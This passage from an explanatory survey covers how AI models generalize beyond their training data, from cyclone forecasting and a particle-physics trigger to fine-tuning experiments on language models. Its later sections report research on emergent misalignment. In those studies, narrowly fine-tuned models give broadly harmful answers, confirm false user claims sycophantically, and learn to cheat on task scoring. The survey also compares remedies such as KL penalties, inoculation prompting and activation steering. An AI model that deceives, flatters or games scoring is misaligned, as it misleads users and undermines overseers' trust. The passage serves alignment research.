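That result does not refute the cyclone experiment. Sun and colleagues compared networks that all made the same type of forecast, so forecast type cannot explain the gap between them. Also, a record for one place may be within the range of a model's training data from other places.

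### From past storms to live forecasts

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 past cyclones from years outside the models' training periods. For 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN forecast storm locations better than the European physical model for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored. But FGN and GenCast, the other AI model in that comparison, tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physical model's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. Part of the problem may be that the training data includes ERA5, which also underestimates cyclones' strongest winds.

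*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a system trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as atmospheric data. The paper reports that the system forecasts intensity better than HAFS, a specialized physical model, and predicts tracks over a day further ahead than the best global models at the same accuracy. Better data appears to have improved the intensity forecasts without a new physical constraint.

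The system has run live since June 2025 and supplies forecasts to the US National Hurricane Center. Live use is a stricter test than a study of past storms because the developers cannot adjust a forecast after seeing the outcome. However, the storms of 2025 and 2026 occurred in a climate close to that of the training years, so good forecasts of them are not evidence of how well the system would forecast in a world 4 degrees warmer.

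### Choosing which particle collisions to keep

The LHCb experiment at CERN studies particles that contain beauty or charm quarks. Its detector produces far too much data to store, so software called the trigger selects which collisions to keep in real time and permanently discards the rest. The particles of interest typically fly about a centimeter before they decay, so the trigger looks for decays displaced from the collision point whose products have high transverse momentum, meaning momentum at right angles to the beam.

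Kitouni and colleagues found that an ordinary network learned to reject the decays farthest from the collision. This was sensible for the simulated training data, because few of the wanted particles live long enough to travel that far, and particles striking the detector's material produce many decays at such distances. But physicists especially want to study the longest-lived particles, and some theories of dark matter predict unknown particles that live even longer. The simulation could not include every particle these theories allow.

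The team therefore required that the network's score never fall as displacement or transverse momentum rises. The trigger keeps any decay whose score passes a threshold, so if it keeps one decay, it also keeps any otherwise identical decay that is more displaced, however far outside the training data that decay lies. The team also limited the network's slope so that small shifts in the detector's calibration cannot change the score sharply. Under this limit, a change of 0.01 in one rescaled input changes the score by at most 0.04.

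In a simplified version with two inputs, the constraints made the network lose a few percent of the wanted decays, averaged over all lifetimes, but it kept a nearly constant share of particles living longer than a few trillionths of a second. Decision trees with built-in monotonicity achieved this too, but their jagged boundaries made the share kept change abruptly, which complicates later measurements. The full network has only four inputs and three layers of 20 units, and it ran four times as fast as the competing decision trees.

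LHCb adopted the network as its main selection algorithm for Run 3, the data-taking period that began in 2022. The published losses in performance were measured on simulated collisions, but the built-in monotonicity also holds for real ones. Unlike energy conservation in the climate networks, this constraint directly provides what its users wanted, which was a trigger that would not discard very displaced decays. Monotonicity was enough for that, even without an accurate estimate of how likely such a decay was to be interesting.

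## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

The LHCb requirement fits in one short formula because displacement can be measured with a single number. Developers of language models want properties that are harder to express as a formula, such as honesty, to hold in situations that no training example covers. They usually try to achieve this by *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Experiments since 2025 have shown that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples about one subject can change a model's answers on many unrelated subjects. Researchers have tried several ways of limiting that spread. Some have worked quite well in tests, but none comes with a proof about the model's behavior.

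### Why honesty cannot be built in like monotonicity

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. It is therefore still a function with a training support. Unlike monotonicity, however, "be honest in new situations" has no agreed formula over text. Developers often train on scores from another model that grades the answers, but the grader is also a fitted model and can be wrong about unfamiliar text.

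Text also has no natural axis along which a model could be monotonic. Work on length generalization orders text by length, but there is no reason for answers to become more honest as questions get longer. Limiting the slope also helps little, since adding the word "not" barely changes a question but can reverse its correct answer.

Tests cover only some situations, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens. If 3,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no dishonest answer, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million conversations, and the bound applies only to prompts from the same source as the test. An exact check would face the hardness results described earlier, and honesty, unlike the properties in those results, has no formula to check.

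### Loose constraints, and what pretraining might add

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that loosely specified constraints leave an AI's behavior in new environments undefined. Let E be the environments in which we know how the AI behaves, and E⁺ the much larger set it may meet after release, including environments it creates itself. An AI that maximizes money has a definite aim throughout E⁺, so we can work out how it would go wrong. It might sacrifice everything else for money, or tamper with the number that records how much it has. The definition of a satisficer, which seeks only a good enough result, does not select one behavior, because many are good enough, including a maximizer's. Similarly, training an AI to show "respect" in E puts only loose limits on what it does in E⁺. Armstrong concludes that such designs seem safer mainly because their failures are harder to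 picture, and that any safe design needs a worked-out account of how its values extend to new situations.

This is the identifiability problem again, with E as the training support. The argument shows that the constraint does not determine the behavior, which is weaker than showing that the behavior will be bad.

One reply is that fine-tuning doesn't have to define respect or honesty from scratch. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text in which people act honestly and dishonestly in many settings. It may already represent honesty in a form that covers situations missing from the fine-tuning data, so that a few examples only have to select it. Pretraining can determine a continuation, as when TimesFM continued the polynomial T as if it were a sine. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which pretraining had an outsized effect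 on a language model's later behavior. This evidence is consistent with the reply, but it doesn't show that the model has the right concepts or that fine-tuning will select them.

The same examples can fit several concepts. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard tests therefore can't provide assurance that widely used general-purpose AI systems are safe. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) gives a clear example of this ambiguity, using a small Gemma model trained on greatest common divisor problems. In some problems the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation. Because the proposed answers were always correct, the data fitted both "confirm what is true" and "confirm what the user says". Training made the model better at math, but it also confirmed more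 false statements, even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. It did this on other math questions and, to a lesser extent, on questions about capital cities and medical advice.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in response to an everyday one. This effect, in which narrow training produces broadly harmful behavior, is called *emergent misalignment*. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues showed that harmless training data can also cause it, using examples of unpopular taste such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

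Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters. They used four datasets, on code, law, medicine and security, each with one version containing good answers and another containing subtly harmful ones. Each fine-tuning run used 5,400 examples. They then asked the model eight general questions, each in three formats, and a second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of the answers to the general questions were misaligned.

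| Subject of the training data | General questions, after training on good answers | General questions, after training on harmful answers | Questions on the training subject, after harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.3% | 4.0% | 51.6% |
| Law | 0.3% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Medicine | 0.0% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Security | 0.1% | 26.3% | 16.8% |

The models trained on law and security gave misaligned answers more often to general questions than to questions on the subject they were trained on, partly because many of their answers on that subject were incoherent and so did not count as misaligned.

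Each figure comes from a single training run and depends heavily on the choice of questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, added 320 questions about harmful topics and 1,414 ordinary user questions. The original questions almost always drew the most misaligned answers, so the rates in the table probably overstate how often an ordinary user would see a misaligned answer.

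### Why training settles on the broad solution

A model fine-tuned on bad legal advice also changes in other ways, though it could in principle learn to give the bad advice and leave everything else unchanged. Forgetting earlier safety training doesn't seem to be the only cause, because fine-tuning on good answers should then do similar damage, and in the table it does far less. Forgetting may still contribute. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more.

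Soligo and colleagues (2026) proposed that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of the finding, general misalignment takes a smaller change to the model's weights and is more stable. Gradient descent starts from the original weights and moves in small steps, so it plausibly reaches the nearer solution first.

Zhang and colleagues tried to steer training toward a narrow solution by changing how the step size varied over time. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice using five schedules, then looked for a run that had learned the training data at least as well as another but answered general questions better. The differences were small and shrank as they asked more questions, as one would expect if they were due to chance. In most of their tests, misalignment rose as the error on the training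 data fell. The penalties described below can still find narrow solutions.

The model's earlier training also partly predicts where misalignment appears. On the two larger question sets, the harmlessness scores of pretrained and fine-tuned models correlated at about 0.3 on average across questions. Measurements of the model's internal activity before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. The rest presumably depends on the fine-tuning data and on chance.

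There is also a theoretical reason to expect training to prefer simple solutions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, which studies an idealized learner that weighs all possible settings of the weights by how well they explain the data. With n examples, the learner prefers the solution with the smaller value of approximately

nL + c log n

where L is the solution's average loss and c measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and c = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.10 and c = 30. The complex solution gains 0.01n from its lower loss and pays 20 log n for its complexity. With 6,000 examples, it gains 60 and pays 174, so the learner prefers the simple solution although it fits worse. The preference reverses only at about 20,000 examples. If both solutions fit equally well, the simpler one always wins. Nobody has measured these quantities for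 emergent misalignment in a way that would test this explanation, and the theory describes the idealized learner, not gradient descent.

### A penalty for departing from the original model

Kaczér and colleagues compared several remedies on the same four harmful datasets. They used the narrow harmful behavior as a stand-in for a specialized skill that a customer might legitimately want. A good remedy should therefore lower the rate of harmful behavior on general questions but leave it high on the training subject. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four datasets.

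| Remedy during fine-tuning | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training subject | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Penalty for changed outputs | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Penalty for changed activations | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| 5% good examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% good examples, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
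| Harmful direction added to activations | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Unwanted trait named in the prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |

The penalty for changed outputs uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the original model gives token y the probability q(y) and the fine-tuned model gives it p(y), the divergence is

D = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

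where the sum runs over all tokens. It is 0 if the two models agree. If the original model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, and the fine-tuned model gives each 50%, D is 0.51. Training minimizes the usual loss plus λD, averaged over the texts in the training data, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty limits behavior on a prompt where the divergence is known to be small. If the divergence between the two models' complete answers to one prompt is D, a classical inequality limits the difference in their probabilities of giving any kind of answer to at most √(D/2). With D = 0.02, a model that originally gave a harmful answer 1% of the time can do so at most 11% of the time. But training constrains only the average divergence on sampled texts, and only softly, so a prompt outside the sample can have any divergence.

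The penalty also makes new skills harder to learn when they require very different outputs. Kaczér and colleagues created arithmetic problems in which the symbols for plus, minus, times and divided by had swapped meanings. Models solved 30% to 38% of them after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0% or 1% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a more realistic test of unfamiliar material, where models scored 45% with it and 42% without. Soligo and colleagues also found that a small amount of further training without the penalty brought the broad misalignment back.

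### Small sets of good examples

A developer who knows what good behavior looks like can add examples of it to the training data. A small set of these examples is called a proxy because it stands in for all the situations that matter. Training on it may or may not protect behavior in situations the set doesn't cover.

Azarbal and colleagues tested seven methods that use such a proxy. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and gave each method about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Mixing these examples into the training data made misalignment slightly worse. The model learned the 300 examples without becoming better aligned in general. Giving them more weight reduced misalignment but also weakened what the model learned from the medical data. Applying the KL penalty to the 300 examples worked better than mixing them in, as did training on pairs of aligned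 and misaligned answers. No method avoided the tradeoff between learning the task and staying aligned.

Yet Kaczér and colleagues lowered the average misalignment rate from 18.8% to 2.2% by adding only about 270 random good examples. The two experiments used different models and cutoffs for misalignment, but the variety of the examples probably matters too. Kaczér and colleagues drew theirs from a broad collection of user requests, and Azarbal and colleagues also got better results after switching to a more diverse proxy.

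Choosing the examples carefully helped further. Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate by

(loss of misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / loss of the aligned model

with a small constant added to the denominator for stability. A high score means that misaligned models find the good answer much less likely than the aligned model does, so training on it pushes against misalignment. They trained these misaligned models on other subjects than the one under test, so the method did not depend on knowing the harmful data in advance. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, which made the trained model's answers less coherent, so they filtered those out. The remaining examples gave the best overall result in the table.

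A toy experiment by Azarbal and colleagues illustrates the weakness of proxies. They taught a small model to assign a color to a point and a word with complete accuracy, then fine-tuned it to swap the colors only for words describing positive emotions. Its accuracy on every other kind of word dropped to zero. Adding a single food word to the new training data restored the right colors for that word but not for most other foods. Adding five words from one category also improved accuracy in other categories, although words for negative emotions recovered slowly. Similarly, in the divisor experiment, only corrections about divisors prevented sycophancy about them.

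Mathematically, a proxy constrains the model's outputs only on the proxy examples. How far its effect spreads to other inputs depends on which inputs the model treats as similar, and a developer can find this out only by testing.

### Removing or adding a direction in the activations

Inside a language model, each token has a list of numbers called its activations, which the layers update in turn. Researchers can often find a direction v in this space that corresponds to a concept, for instance by comparing activations on harmful and harmless answers. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes that direction while the model trains. If v has length 1, each list of activations h becomes

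h − (v·h)v

where v·h measures how much of the concept h contains. For h = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), v·h is 3, and the result is (3.2, −2.4). Its product with v is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, so nothing remains along v. Training then can't lower its loss by using that direction at that point in the network, and has to fit the data some other way.

This is a hard constraint on the activations during training, but not on the answers, and the projection is not applied when people use the model. Even during training, the concept may survive in another form. Suppose a second coordinate is 1 or −1, equally often, when the model is about to answer harmfully, and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0 in both cases, so comparing averages finds no direction to remove, but its square is 1 when the model is about to answer harmfully and 0 otherwise. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring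 Models through their Internal Representations*, found that projecting out a concept in image models can leave behind information that a quadratic formula recovers.

Preventive steering adds a harmful direction to the model's activations during training. Each activation h becomes h + αe, where e is the average difference between activations under an "evil" instruction and a "helpful" one, and α scales it. Because this addition already makes harmful answers more likely, the weights need to change less to produce them. Users get the model without αe.

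This remedy had the lowest rate of misaligned answers to general questions in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, but it also interfered with learning. In the legal dataset, misaligned answers on the training subject fell from 22.7% to 3.9%, so the model had mostly failed to learn the task. The interference was greater in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training rewards the correct ones. Without the remedy, this training raised a small model's accuracy on school math problems from 66% to 91%. With α = 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with α = 5 it fell to 38%.

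### Naming the unwanted trait during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the start of every training example, then leaves it out after training. This doesn't require access to the model's activations. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

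Normally, training on a question x and an answer y minimizes −log p(y | x). With an instruction s, it minimizes

−log p(y | s, x)

If the instruction already raises the probability p of the unwanted trait to 0.99, the loss from that trait is only 0.01, compared with 4.6 when p is 0.01. The pressure to change is proportional to 1 − p, which falls from 0.99 to 0.01. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model broadly.

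They tested this on emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code, cheating on task scoring, or unpopular tastes. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. The instruction has to describe the trait. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a nearly identical one that mentioned only writing code did not.

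Kaczér and colleagues got weaker results, with an average rate of 11.5% compared with 18.8% for no remedy. The method worked better in their larger model, but there it also interfered with learning the narrow behavior. A likely reason for the weak results is that the method works only if the instruction produces the trait. Wichers and colleagues, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that elicit the trait more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that standard instructions often failed to elicit any harmful answers, perhaps because the original model refused. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

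Inoculation depends on extrapolation. The instruction appears in every training input but in no later input, so the loss never measures the behavior the developer wants. The formula explains why training puts less pressure on the model to change, but it does not limit how the model answers without the instruction. Tan and colleagues found that various other instructions still brought out broad misalignment in inoculated models. One was "You write insecure code", which does not ask for harmful answers in general and did not appear in training. They had no explanation for this.

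### Confining updates to chosen parameters

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control where in the network a model learns from each example. They replace an activation a with

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the training signal. The sum always equals a, so the network's output doesn't change. But the signal that travels back through a is multiplied by m. With m = 1, the example trains the weights behind a as usual, and with m = 0, it doesn't train them through this path at all. A developer could send all the examples of a harmful skill to one part of the network and delete that part after training.

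Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every image of 0 to 4. Withholding data does not achieve this separation, because a network trained on only one group of digits could also encode the other well.

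Researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single coordinate of its activations. After training, the words most closely tied to that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only "California". Adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California.

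This spread to related words is useful when a developer can label only some of the harmful examples, but it also means that deleting the coordinate could remove other knowledge unintentionally. The mask exactly limits which weights an example can update. However, the rest of the network can still learn the same skill from unlabeled examples, and its weights may combine harmless knowledge into a harmful answer. Azarbal and colleagues suggest trying gradient routing against misaligned generalization, but it was not among their seven methods.

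### Steering a finished model

Activation steering changes a model's activations while the model is in use, typically from h to h + αv, and leaves its weights unchanged. Users can adjust α or switch the steering off at any time. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including written instructions and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the models express a given concept in their answers. The paper also measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, math, bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse.

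No form of activation steering expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written instruction without causing more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally caused more damage. Trained interventions usually did better than directions taken directly from average activations.

The researchers then chose each method's strength using English prompts and tested the methods at those strengths on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. The table shows some of the results for the smaller model. Concept expression and relevance to the user's request are each scored from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes from the unsteered model's scores in the same language.

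| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Overall gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| Learned direction, adjusted for each token (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Difference of averages (DiffMean) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |
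| Learned flow through activation space (FLAS) | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 43% |

The last column combines concept expression, relevance and fluency into a score that is 0 if any of them is 0. For most methods, the concept carried over to the new languages but the answers strayed further from what the user had asked, which a developer checking only for the concept would have missed. The test covers one kind of unfamiliar input on two small models, and the concepts were ordinary topics and styles, so it is only indirect evidence about traits such as honesty.

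The formula h + αv fixes the change in the activations exactly but doesn't say what later layers will do with it. A change just before the last step is easier to analyze. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add a vector u there and penalize it by an approximation of the KL divergence it causes,

½ uᵀFu

where the matrix F records how strongly each direction affects the token probabilities. The approximation is accurate for small u, and they state that it guarantees nothing for large ones. They also prove a cruder limit that holds for any u and any preceding text. If S is the sum of the squared changes in the scores that the model converts into token probabilities, the divergence for that token is at most S/2.

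With S = 0.02, the divergence is at most 0.01 per token, so by the inequality used earlier, no next-token probability can change by more than 7 percentage points. Over a 100-token answer, however, the divergence can add up to 1, which would allow the probability of a given kind of answer to change by as much as 71 points. The limit also restricts only the distance from the original model, so if that model would answer an unfamiliar question dishonestly, staying close to it preserves the dishonesty.

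Castillo and colleagues instead build control into pretraining. Their model, with 3 billion parameters, receives a separate list of features that the next stretch of text should or should not have, chosen from 844. During pretraining, the features describe the text that follows, and the model learns to rely on them. The model could be steered about as well as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary model of similar size, and resisted attempts to counteract the steering much better, though it had trained on less than 5% as many tokens. No path in the network leads from the text back to the part that processes the features, so it is a hard constraint that a user's prompt can't alter the list. However, the model learned from examples how closely to follow the features, and the evidence that it continues to follow them comes from the particular attacks that the researchers tried.
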